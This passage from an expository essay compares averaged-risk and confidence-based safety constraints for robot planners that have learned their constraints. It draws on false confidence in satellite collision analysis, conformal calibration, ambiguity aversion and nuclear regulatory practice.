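The confidence constraint has the same problem, because its confidence is also a posterior probability. Here v(θ) is either 0 or 1, so the posterior probability that v(θ) ≤ ε is 0.92 for σ = 10 m and 0.992 for σ = 100 m. With the designers' thresholds, the path satisfies the confidence constraint once σ exceeds 16 m, and the averaged constraint only once σ exceeds 80 m.

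The next table shows how often each constraint would rule out a path through the *true* centre. It assumes a flat prior and an estimate whose standard deviation across datasets is σ.

| σ | Violation probability computed for a path through the estimate | Averaged constraint rules out the dangerous path | Confidence constraint rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.68 | over 99% | 99% |
| 10 m | 0.080 | 96% | 67% |
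| 20 m | 0.040 | 90% | never |
| 100 m | 0.008 | never | never |

A vague posterior gives low probability to any small region, forbidden or permitted, so it does not always favour the risky choice. If the robot instead had to stay inside a permitted corridor 2 m wide, the computed violation probability for the best guess would be 0.92 at σ = 10 m and 0.992 at σ = 100 m, and the planner would keep the robot still. Balch and colleagues name problems with a closed failure region, such as the disc, as strong candidates for severe trouble.

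### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that this is not peculiar to satellites. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over a continuous unknown. Choose a level of belief, say 99%, and a frequency, say 95%. Then, for any true value θ*, there is a false proposition to which the method assigns a probability of at least 99% in at least 95% of datasets. They call this defect *false confidence*. The proof takes three steps:

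1. The peak of the posterior density varies with the data, but there is some number M that it stays below in at least 95% of datasets.
2. Draw a neighbourhood around θ* with volume 0.01/M. In those datasets, its posterior probability is at most M × 0.01/M = 0.01.
3. The proposition that the unknown lies outside this neighbourhood is false, and it receives the remaining 0.99.

For the disc with σ = 10 m, the density of the sideways offset never exceeds 0.04 per metre. The posterior probability that the offset falls within the 2 m strip around the path is therefore at most 0.08, and the probability that the path is clear is at least 0.92, whatever the data and wherever the disc actually is.

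The last step of the proof relies on additivity, which requires that any probability not given to a proposition go to its negation. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) stresses that the theorem applies to every additive method, so the problem does not come from a method's Bayesian features.

The theorem guarantees only that some afflicted proposition exists, as Martin (2024) notes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, which gives a partial answer to the question. With precise data, the neighbourhood in the proof may be a millimetre wide and of no practical interest. For a learned constraint, the designers can check whether false confidence matters by comparing the size of the forbidden region with the spread of the posterior.

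### Replies from the Bayesian side

In the theorem, the truth is fixed and the data vary, as in the table above, where the disc always lay on the path. But suppose the robot's yards are 1 km wide and the disc is equally likely to be anywhere in each yard. A given straight path then hits the disc in only 0.2% of yards. A robot that drove straight ahead without any data would therefore break the rule in only 0.2% of yards, even though it would never detect a disc in its way.

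*A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) is critical of posterior probabilities, but it states that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. The paper by Chen and van der Vaart gives a related identity: the coverage of a Bayesian tolerance region, averaged over truths drawn from the prior, equals its posterior level averaged over the data. If the yards follow the prior, a planner whose policies always satisfy the confidence constraint at 95% therefore keeps the risk within its bound in at least 95% of yards, though it may exceed the bound every time in some rare kind of yard.

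This reply is much weaker for a flat prior that the designers chose for convenience. Such a prior favors larger separations. If every position in the plane is equally probable, the probability of a separation below r grows with r², so very small separations start out improbable.

*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that dilution and false confidence are different problems, and that a method can avoid dilution and still produce an additive distribution. It cites a simulation by Cunen and colleagues (2020) that used a confidence distribution, which assigns confidence to values of the separation and is calibrated over repeated datasets. The true separation was 1.99 and the combined radius 2, so the objects only just collided. The confidence in a collision was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every noise level. An alarm threshold of 0.01 would therefore miss 1% of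 such collisions, however poor the tracking.

Others give up additivity. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (Cella and Martin, 2023) assigns each proposition two numbers, its possibility and its support. If the data are poor, a proposition and its negation can both be fully possible and both lack support. For the sideways position of the disc, the method gives "the path is clear" a support of 0 when the path runs through the estimated centre, for every σ. To reach a support of 0.95, the path has to pass at least 1.96σ + 1 m from the estimated centre. The detour therefore widens as the data get worse, from about 21 m for σ = 10 m to 197 m for σ = 100 m.

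Balch and colleagues' practical advice has the same effect. They propose drawing an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations, collisions will occur in at most 0.227% of close approaches if the position errors are normal and unbiased.

### Why NASA does not act on diluted probabilities

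NASA's conjunction analysts accept the diagnosis but reject the remedy. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, classifies a low collision probability based on good data as "Safe" and a low but diluted one as "No Conclusion". It compares the diluted case to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not side by side, but only because any two particular cars rarely are.

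Nevertheless, the analysts recommend treating a diluted probability like any other when deciding whether to manoeuvre. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's mission and can go wrong, so they presume a miss unless there is good evidence of danger. They add that operators already accept a much larger risk of collision with debris they can't avoid because it isn't tracked. Of roughly 500,000 pieces big enough to destroy a satellite, only about 22,000 were in the catalogue.

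Hejduk and colleagues also counted how often more cautious rules would require action, using about 11,000 past events for twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the usual rule required action in 48 of the events with diluted probabilities. A rule that used the highest probability obtainable by shrinking the uncertainty required it in 95, and a rule based on overlap with a 95% ellipse required it in 364. One day before, the counts were 33, 75 and 335.

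Seven years after Balch and colleagues' paper, Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, again defended the presumption of a miss, which NASA abandons when the computed probability exceeds 0.0001. They warn that adding caution at every step of an analysis makes it impossible to tell how cautious the result is. They also doubt that an operator with poor data can design a manoeuvre that is certain to reduce the risk. But the 0.0001 threshold has the same defect as the older one. By the formula above, the computed probability for a head-on collision cannot exceed 0.0001 once S exceeds about 71R.

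These arguments concern the downsides of acting, and they don't make the diluted probability a good measure of risk in a particular encounter. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, two of the analysts and a colleague (Morris, Hejduk and Newman) concede a related weakness, which is that the sum of many computed collision probabilities may not match the long-term frequency of collisions. The case for inaction is also weaker for the delivery robot, which can usually stop and ask someone where the disc is. Balch and colleagues similarly recommend that satellite operators who still have several days collect more tracking data before deciding.

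### How far a wrong posterior can mislead

A posterior may also be narrow and wrong. Let p be the posterior that follows from the correct prior and likelihood, and q the one the planner uses. Their *total variation distance* η is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of hypotheses. To turn q into p, one has to move an amount η of probability from some hypotheses to others. Moving it can change the average risk by at most η times the range of v(θ), and it can change the confidence by at most η:

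| E_p[v] − E_q[v] | ≤ η · (max v − min v) ≤ η

| P_p(v ≤ ε) − P_q(v ≤ ε) | ≤ η

A planner can still guarantee the averaged constraint from η alone by requiring a computed average of at most α − η. With α = 0.01, no policy can meet this requirement once η exceeds 0.01. The planner can guarantee the confidence constraint by requiring a computed confidence of at least 1 − β + η, which is possible up to η = 0.05 if β = 0.05. Small limits therefore require an accurate posterior. The averaged constraint tolerates less error here only because designers usually choose a smaller α than β.

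Within these bounds, the average risk changes gradually, because moving probability m from one hypothesis to another changes it by m times the difference in v. The confidence constraint switches abruptly between satisfied and violated when the total probability of the too-risky hypotheses crosses β.

The robot's yard example shows both effects. If the designers had given the medium and large zones equal prior probabilities of 0.20, the posterior after the drive across the strip would have been 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The distance η between the two posteriors is only 0.02. The shortcut's average risk rises from 0.013 to 0.021, while its confidence drops from 0.97 to exactly 0.95, the lowest value that still passes. The designers can't learn which prior was better from further drives across the strip.

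The model of the driver matters just as much. The next table varies only the assumed chance, 0.1 in the original example, that a driver crosses a forbidden strip through inattention.

| Assumed chance of inattention | Posterior of the large zone | Shortcut: average risk | Shortcut: confidence | Ordinary route: average risk | Ordinary route: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0073 | 0.984 | 0.0045 | 0.947 |
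| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 0.0068 | 0.900 |
| 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.023 | 0.945 | 0.0107 | 0.818 |

The shortcut passes both constraints at 0.05 but fails both at 0.20, where the ordinary route also fails both. Few designers could tell from experience which of these three numbers is right.

More data can make such an error worse. Suppose the same driver crosses the strip three times and the planner treats the three drives as independent. The posterior probability of the large zone drops to 0.0009, and both routes easily satisfy both constraints. But if this driver has a habit of cutting across, the second and third drives add no evidence, and the correct probability is still 0.03.

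### When the true constraint is not among the hypotheses

If the set of hypotheses leaves out θ*, the posterior probability of θ* stays at zero however much data the planner receives. Suppose the real zone also covers ground to the west, where the long detour runs. The planner computes an average risk of 0.002 and a confidence of 1 for the detour, but the robot may break the rule on every run, so neither number limits v(θ*). As data accumulate, the posterior typically settles on the available hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, but that hypothesis can still be wrong about places the demonstrators never visited. The robot arm that hit an unmodelled box had this problem.

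Designers can reserve some probability r for "none of the above" and assume the worst, v = 1, in that case. The detour's average risk becomes r + 0.002(1 − r), which stays within 0.01 only if r is at most 0.008. The designers therefore have to be 99.2% sure that their list is complete before the averaged constraint lets the robot take even its safest route, whereas 95% is enough under the confidence constraint. They have to choose r by judgement, because a catch-all hypothesis makes no predictions about the demonstrations and Bayes' rule therefore gives no way to update it.

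### When posterior confidence is also coverage

Chen and van der Vaart prove that, for large samples and under two conditions, the Bayesian guarantee for both kinds of tolerance region also holds for each fixed truth. The first condition is that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies, so that the posterior approaches a normal distribution around an estimate that itself varies around the truth with the same spread. The second is a stability condition on the set of hypotheses under which the region contains enough of the future measurements. As the data grow, this set must approach a fixed shape when measured from the estimate in units of the posterior's spread.

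With little data, posterior confidence matches the actual success rate less closely. Chen and van der Vaart simulated 18 measurements in six groups and computed intervals that should contain at least 90% of future values with 95% posterior confidence. They repeated this 1,000 times in each of several settings. Depending on the setting, between 2.8% and 9.3% of the intervals contained less than 90% of future values, instead of the intended 5%.

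For the disc, the guarantee depends on the ratio of σ to the disc's radius. When σ is far below 1 m, even a path that just touches the edge of the disc wrongly passes the confidence constraint in only about 5% of datasets, as intended. At σ = 20 m, it passes in every dataset. The theorem also requires data about everything relevant to safety, which demonstrations often do not provide.

### Calibrating on past cases instead

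Conformal prediction sets a safety margin without a posterior, using the errors a predictor made in past cases. Its main assumption is that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply conformal prediction to robot motion planning where the obstacle positions are known but the model of the robot's motion is imperfect. For each past planning problem, they record the largest gap between the predicted and actual trajectories. The planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by a high quantile of these gaps. Any plan that works with these margins under the imperfect model works in reality with probability at least 1 − α.

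In simulations of a small quadrotor, with 100 calibration problems and a target of 90%, every plan the planner returned reached its goal safely, compared with about 55% without the margins. The experiments only approximate the method in the proof, because they used ten control sequences per problem, while the proof takes the largest gap over all feasible sequences.

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) addresses an unknown constraint. Its method, DISC, starts from a family of candidate sets of decisions that shrink as a caution level λ rises. For every past case in which the true constraint later became known, DISC finds the lowest λ at which all the decisions in the set would have been safe. It then uses a high quantile of these levels for the new case. Because the guarantee covers the whole set at once, the planner can pick the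 best decision in it.

For the delivery company, λ could be the width of a margin around the predicted zone, and the past cases could be 100 yards surveyed afterwards. For a 95% guarantee, DISC uses the 96th smallest of the 100 margins. The 95% is an average over the new yard and the 100 calibration yards. Once the company has its margin, the share of future yards in which that margin is wide enough is fixed but unknown. If the yards are independent and no two margins are equal, there is a 44% chance that this share is below 95%.

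To be 95% confident that the share is at least 95%, the company has to use the 99th smallest margin, which is the second-largest of the 100 values. The averaged guarantee uses the fifth-largest. The drug manufacturer's two tolerance limits have the same ranks. The averaged guarantee needs at least 19 surveyed yards, and the guarantee with 95% confidence needs at least 59. Without the posterior, the company still has to choose between the two guarantees, but the confidence now refers to the draw of the calibration data.

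Natraj and colleagues offer the averaged form and state explicitly that it is not a guarantee for each task. Bao and colleagues prove both forms, for different versions of DISC. The basic version has the averaged guarantee. A version that also uses the calibration data to choose the shape of the candidate sets has a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ given those data, but its safety level is lower than 1 − α by up to

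C · √( ( d ln(en/d) + ln(2/δ) ) / n )

where n is the number of cases, d measures the complexity of the family of sets, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Even with C = 1, d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the reduction is 0.11 for 1,000 cases, more than twice an α of 0.05. Bao and colleagues also describe two ways to recover the exact level 1 − α, by repeating the optimisation for every possible value of the unknown or by splitting the data, and both return to the averaged form.

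Dilution can reappear in DISC as a real frequency across yards. If the estimated centre of the disc is typically off by 100 m, a candidate set containing only the path through the estimate is safe in 99.2% of yards, so DISC can accept it at a 95% target. In the other 0.8%, the robot crosses the disc on every run.

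## Is there good reason to care about more than the average risk?

A robot that always breaks the rule in 0.8% of yards and never in the others has the same average risk on a single run as a robot with a 0.8% chance of breaking it in each yard. Which robot a designer should prefer, if either, depends on how the loss grows with v(θ) and on what the designer can still find out.

### The case for the average

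Suppose a violation costs L and the robot makes one run. Its expected loss is

E[ L · v(θ) | D ] = L · E[ v(θ) | D ]

so the posterior affects the expected loss only through the average risk. Two policies with the same average risk are equally good, however differently v(θ) is spread.

Pearl (1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, considers a coin from a dishonest gambler's basement. The coin has probability 0.8 of being fair, 0.1 of being biased to land heads with probability 0.6, and 0.1 of being biased to land heads with probability 0.4. Most people feel less sure about this coin than about one from their own pocket, but anyone betting on the next toss should use the average, 0.5, just as for a fair coin. In the same debate, Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, showed that a joint distribution over ordinary events can always replace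 probabilities of probabilities.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reaches the same result for decision analysis, using nuclear power plants as the example. He imagines a "definitive number", which a person would assign as the probability of an event if they knew it. For the delivery robot, this is v(θ\*). Without further information, consistency requires the person to use the mean of the definitive number's distribution, rather than the median that some had suggested. On the shortcut, the median of v(θ) is 0.001 and the mean is 0.013, so a designer who used the median would understate the risk of the next run by a factor of 13.

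The average also has the advantage of not depending on which uncertainties the designers assign to the hypothesis and which to chance. Pearl notes that a model with enough physics would predict nearly every coin toss with certainty, but would leave the starting conditions unknown. Suppose the designers likewise made this afternoon's gusts part of θ. Then v(θ) would be 0 or 1 under every hypothesis. The ordinary route's average risk would still be 0.0068, but its confidence would rise from 0.90 to 0.993, and it would pass the confidence constraint it failed before, although nothing about the yard or the robot had changed.

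A defender of the confidence constraint can reply that the line isn't arbitrary. Only the zone belongs in θ, because it will be in the same place tomorrow, while the gusts will be different. This is a good reply for a robot that runs every day, but it's hard to see why the distinction should matter for a robot that makes a single trip.

### Where the argument for the mean stops

Pearl's own examples show how much the mean can leave out. In one, a defective machine makes 49% two-headed coins, 49% two-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The probability of heads on the first toss of a new coin is 0.5. If the first two tosses come up tails and heads, the coin must be fair, and the probability of heads on the next toss is still 0.5. But a bet that the next two tosses will match has a 0.99 chance of winning when the coin is new and a 0.5 chance once it is known to be fair.

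Howard gives the general rule that the probability of a given number of occurrences in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of the definitive number's distribution, which are the averages of v, v² and so on up to vⁿ. The probability of a violation in one run therefore depends only on the mean, while the probability of any violation in 100 runs can depend on the first 100 moments. This is why the shortcut had a higher average risk than the ordinary route but a lower chance of any violation in 100 runs. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, make the broader point that uncertainty about a probability can matter to a decision whenever the expected performance is a nonlinear function of that probability.

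This limits the case for the average risk but not for averaging in general, so the dispute is largely about which loss to average. For example, a designer who wants to avoid any violation in 100 runs can average the probability of at least one violation, 1 − (1 − v)^100, over the posterior and choose the route with the lowest result.

### A loss that depends on a limit

The confidence constraint also follows from an average, if the loss has a threshold. Chen and van der Vaart trace the Bayesian form of the constraint to Aitchison's analysis of utilities. The simplest argument of this kind needs only two payoffs. Suppose a regulator decides whether to certify that a route's violation probability is at most ε. A correct certificate is worth G, a wrong one costs B, and a refusal is worth nothing. The expected value of certifying is

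G · P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) − B · P( v(θ) > ε | D )

which is at least zero exactly when

P( v(θ) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ B / (G + B)

This is the confidence constraint with β = G/(G + B). The derivation gives meaning to a β of 0.05, which designers might otherwise set by habit, because it implies that a wrong certificate is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. With G = 1 and B = 19, certifying the shortcut is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.40, and certifying the ordinary route is worth 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.0.

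Some people do face such a loss. A company may have a contract that pays in full if the violation rate over a year stays below 1% and otherwise lets the customer cancel. A regulator's certificate is a statement about a rate, and it is either true or false. The long-run rate will eventually be known, so the statement can be tested empirically. This answers Pearl's objection to probabilities of probabilities, which is that no observation of a single event can show whether its probability was right.

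But few people who care about the harm itself have this loss, because it treats v = 0.011 and v = 1 alike. Suppose one policy has v(θ) = 0.011 with posterior probability 0.06, and another has v(θ) = 1 with posterior probability 0.04. Both have v(θ) = 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first fails the confidence constraint and the second passes, although the second has an average risk of 0.04, about 60 times that of the first. A regulator who certified only the second would issue true certificates more often than one who did the reverse, but would allow many more violations. The CVaR, the average over the worst 5% of the posterior, sensibly ranks the second policy as riskier, at 0.8 compared with 0.011 for the first.

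### A penalty that rises with v(θ)

Economists who study *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, have a smoother way to give bad hypotheses extra weight. In a standard example by Daniel Ellsberg, event A has probability 1/3, and events B and C share the other 2/3 in an unknown proportion. Many people are averse to this ambiguity, so they would rather bet on A than on B, and on "B or C" than on "A or C". No single probability for B justifies both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3.

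Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, represent such preferences with two averages, one inside the other. For each hypothesis, the decision maker computes the expected utility of an act f, applies an increasing function φ to it, and averages the results over the hypotheses:

V(f) = E_θ[ φ( E[ u(f) | θ ] ) ]

If φ is linear, the two averages combine into one overall mean, and only that mean matters. If φ is concave, meaning its graph flattens as utility rises, the decision maker dislikes expected utility varying across hypotheses. In an earlier version of the paper, Klibanoff and colleagues interpret this as greater caution about a guess than about a lottery with known odds. For example, someone may put the chance that a certain expert is right at 20% and still trust that number less than the 20% of a fair draw.

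If a violation has utility −1 and a safe run 0, the expected utility under θ is −v(θ). Klibanoff and colleagues also derive an exponential φ, for which the degree of aversion, written a here, is constant. It gives each policy a penalized risk of

(1/a) · ln E[ e^(a·v(θ)) | D ]

This is the known violation probability that the decision maker would find exactly as bad as the uncertain one.

| Aversion a | Shortcut | Ordinary route | Long detour |
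|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average risk) | 0.013 | 0.0068 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.0069 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.0080 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| No upper limit (worst hypothesis) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The ordinary route stays within a limit of 0.01 until a reaches about 23, while the shortcut exceeds it for every value of a. There is no jump at v = 0.01, and a hypothesis with v = 1 counts far more than one with v = 0.011.

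Klibanoff and colleagues see another advantage of the smooth model over rules that use only the worst probability in a set. Under those rules, a larger set could mean either that the analyst knows less or that the analyst has become more cautious. The smooth model separates the two, because the posterior represents the decision maker's beliefs and φ represents their aversion to ambiguity. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, provide a foundation for the model when the decision maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. A long series of monitored runs in one yard would reveal v(θ\*).

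Choosing a is difficult. The theory gives no basis for deciding whether a delivery company should use 1 or 100, and experiments give little guidance. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis applied the same exponential form to reinforcement learning, with the expected return under each model in place of −v(θ). In a grid world, the cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically, with only a minor difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the agent with the weakest aversion was overly cautious, while agents with 10 and 100 times as much aversion behaved much like a neutral learner. In theory, stronger aversion should make an agent more cautious, so the differences probably have more to do with training than with attitudes to ambiguity.

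### A free forecast that makes the robot less safe

Aversion to ambiguity also has a drawback that appears only when new information arrives between planning and acting. Suppose a flower bed lies on the east or the west side of a path, with probability 0.5 each, and the wind is equally likely to blow east or west. If it blows towards the bed, the robot has a 0.2 chance of a violation, and otherwise it has none. The path's violation probability is therefore 0.1 whichever side the bed is on. Another route has a known violation probability of 0.12.

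A planner with a = 10 prefers the path, whose penalized risk is 0.1. Suppose the planner is then offered a free and accurate wind forecast. If the forecast is east, v(θ) for the path becomes 0.2 or 0, depending on where the bed is, and the penalized risk rises to 0.143. A west forecast has the same effect. The planner therefore switches to the other route whatever the forecast is, which raises the average risk from 0.10 to 0.12. A planner that foresees this would rather not hear the forecast. The confidence constraint has the same defect. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the path passes before the forecast and fails after it, although its average risk is 0.1 throughout.

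This planner violates *dynamic consistency*, which requires a decision maker to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. It could keep to its plan by continuing to count what would have happened in the other wind, but that would violate *consequentialism*, which requires ignoring outcomes that can no longer occur. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, work out when smooth ambiguity-averse preferences can satisfy both principles for a given piece of news. They can if every hypothesis predicts with certainty which news will arrive, or if the only ambiguity is about how probable each piece of news is. Otherwise φ must be exponential and the beliefs must, roughly, treat the unknowns relevant after one piece of news as independent of those relevant after the other. The example meets none of these conditions,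 because both hypotheses give each wind a probability of 0.5, the position of the bed is still ambiguous after the forecast, and the same bed matters in both winds.

Economists disagree about how damaging this is. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that most economists would call aversion to information and sensitivity to sunk costs absurd or irrational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these behaviours reflect a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. A modeller can have any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and full freedom in representing attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's position seems stronger for a machine, because its designers choose its preferences and few would knowingly build one that is better off without information such as a weather forecast.

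The averaged constraint doesn't avoid such reversals entirely, because it too is a cap. A route with a risk of 0.02 on windy days and 0 on calm ones passes at α = 0.01 if half the days are windy, but fails once the forecast is for wind. Designers can avoid these reversals completely only by replacing the cap with a fixed penalty per violation and minimising total expected loss.

Averaging doesn't remove every computational difficulty either. Planners usually rely on dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study which summaries of an uncertain return allow this, among those that depend only on the return's distribution and never fall when the return rises. If one unknown model stays fixed throughout,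 only the worst case and the best case work for all problems. Percentiles and CVaR don't, and neither does the plain average, which works only if a new model is drawn at every step.

Their example has a process that continues at each step with an unknown probability X, uniform between 0 and 1, and earns 1 per step until it ends. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. The correct average value is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386, but substituting this value into the usual equation gives 1.347. The equation does not account for the fact that surviving a step is evidence of a high X. For the average, a planner can fix this by storing the current posterior along with the state, but this makes the problem much larger.

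### Equal average risk, different value of asking

Howard's rule applies to decisions made without further information. A robot that learned its constraint from a person can often ask that person another question, in which case the spread of v(θ) matters even for a single run.

Pearl discusses a medical case from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A specialist sees a patient with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is in that clinic. The specialist may want to ask many questions before deciding whether to do an endoscopy. If the probability is still 10% after the questions, the specialist may reasonably go ahead, because no further answer is likely to change the probability much.

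Suppose a robot works in two yards where a violation costs €1,000. Each yard has a detour with an expected cost of €12, which is €10 for the delay plus €2 for its 0.002 risk of a violation. In the first yard, the zone is fully known, and the direct path has a violation probability of 0.01 because of the wind. In the second yard, the direct path crosses a patch that is off limits with probability 0.10. If the patch is off limits, the violation probability is 0.10, and otherwise it is 0. Both direct paths have an average risk of 0.01 and an expected cost of €10, so without further information the robot should take the direct path in both yards.

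If the robot can ask the demonstrator about the zone, the answer changes nothing in the first yard. In the second, the robot takes the direct path at no cost if the patch is open and the detour if it isn't, for an expected cost of 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 12 = €1.20. The answer is therefore worth €8.80, or €6.84 if the demonstrator is right only 90% of the time. A robot that has to pay €3 for a person's time should ask only in the second yard.

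Howard also proves that knowing whether the event will occur is always worth at least as much as knowing the definitive number. Here, knowing in advance whether a violation will occur would be worth €9.88 in either yard. The yards differ only in how much of that information a person can supply, because the demonstrator knows the zone but not the gusts.

The confidence constraint distinguishes the two yards. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first path passes, and the second fails with a confidence of 0.90. A designer could therefore treat a failure as a signal to ask, though a crude one. Suppose a locked gate raises the cost of the detour in the second yard to €150. Even if the patch is off limits, the direct path costs only €100 in expectation, so the robot should take it whatever the answer is. Asking is now worthless, but the confidence is still 0.90. Pearl makes a similar point about a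 patient who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor is no surer of the 10%, but can't reduce that uncertainty.

So this argument counts against comparing fixed policies by their average risk alone, but not against averaging itself. A planner that minimises expected cost and includes "ask, then decide" among its policies will ask in the right yard. The spread of v(θ) is mainly useful to a planner that can't evaluate such plans.

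### What nuclear regulators chose

Nuclear engineers have faced this choice for decades. In their risk assessments, they estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core, using failure rates that are themselves uncertain. Kaplan and Garrick, in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), argued that a single number can't convey a risk and recommended stating results as a "probability of frequency", a distribution over the unknown accident frequency. This distribution corresponds to the posterior distribution of v(θ).

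A regulator who receives such a distribution still has to compare it with a limit. In 1997, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed the treatment of uncertainty in this comparison among three policy issues to settle before completing new guidance on changes to licensed plants. That guidance, NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174, uses mean values, as did the Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals. American reactor regulation therefore applies a constraint very close to the averaged one.

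For an uncertain failure rate, the mean is a more cautious choice than it may sound, because analysts often describe such rates by a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median and lies at the 76th percentile. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, the mean is 50 times the median and lies at the 92nd percentile. Greater uncertainty about the rate thus raises the mean. In the disc example, greater uncertainty about the disc's position lowered the computed risk of driving through it, so the reassuring result in the nuclear case depends on the shape of the distribution.

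The NRC doesn't rely on the mean alone. Under NRC guidance, decision makers should consider how uncertainties, including those from simplified models and omissions from the analysis, could affect the comparison with the limits. No percentile of the computed distribution accounts for these omissions either.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule for a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), limits the mean and median radiation dose. Applicants must draw random samples from the entire range of every uncertain parameter, compute the resulting doses, and show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean and median meet the limit. This confidence concerns only the simulation error, which comes from using a finite number of samples, so it doesn't make the rule a confidence constraint. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, appear to prefer the confidence form,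 so established practice doesn't settle the question in general.

### Which facts about a deployment matter

The average is easiest to defend when the harms add up and the unknowns differ from place to place. If 10,000 robots each take the shortcut in a different yard, the number of violations will be close to the expected 130. The company can plan for that harm, and a stricter rule about any single yard would mostly slow the robots down.

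Suppose instead that all the robots share one unknown. The constraint is a rule about what counts as a garden, which every robot learned from the same demonstrations, and the three hypotheses are three readings of that rule. The expected number of violations is still 130, but there is now a 97% chance of about 10 violations and a 3% chance of about 4,000. A company that could pay for 130 violations but would have to close after 1,000 has a threshold loss, with ε = 0.1. It should choose β by comparing the cost of closing with what the deliveries earn.

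It also matters how accurate the designers' numbers are. To compute an average risk, they need the violation probability v(θ) under every hypothesis, including improbable ones that nobody has studied. The shortcut fails the averaged constraint if its violation probability in the large zone is 0.40 and passes if it is 0.30. For the confidence constraint, they only need to know whether that probability is above 0.01, which is much easier to establish. But the result then depends entirely on the posterior probability of the large zone, and the shortcut fails if that exceeds 0.05.
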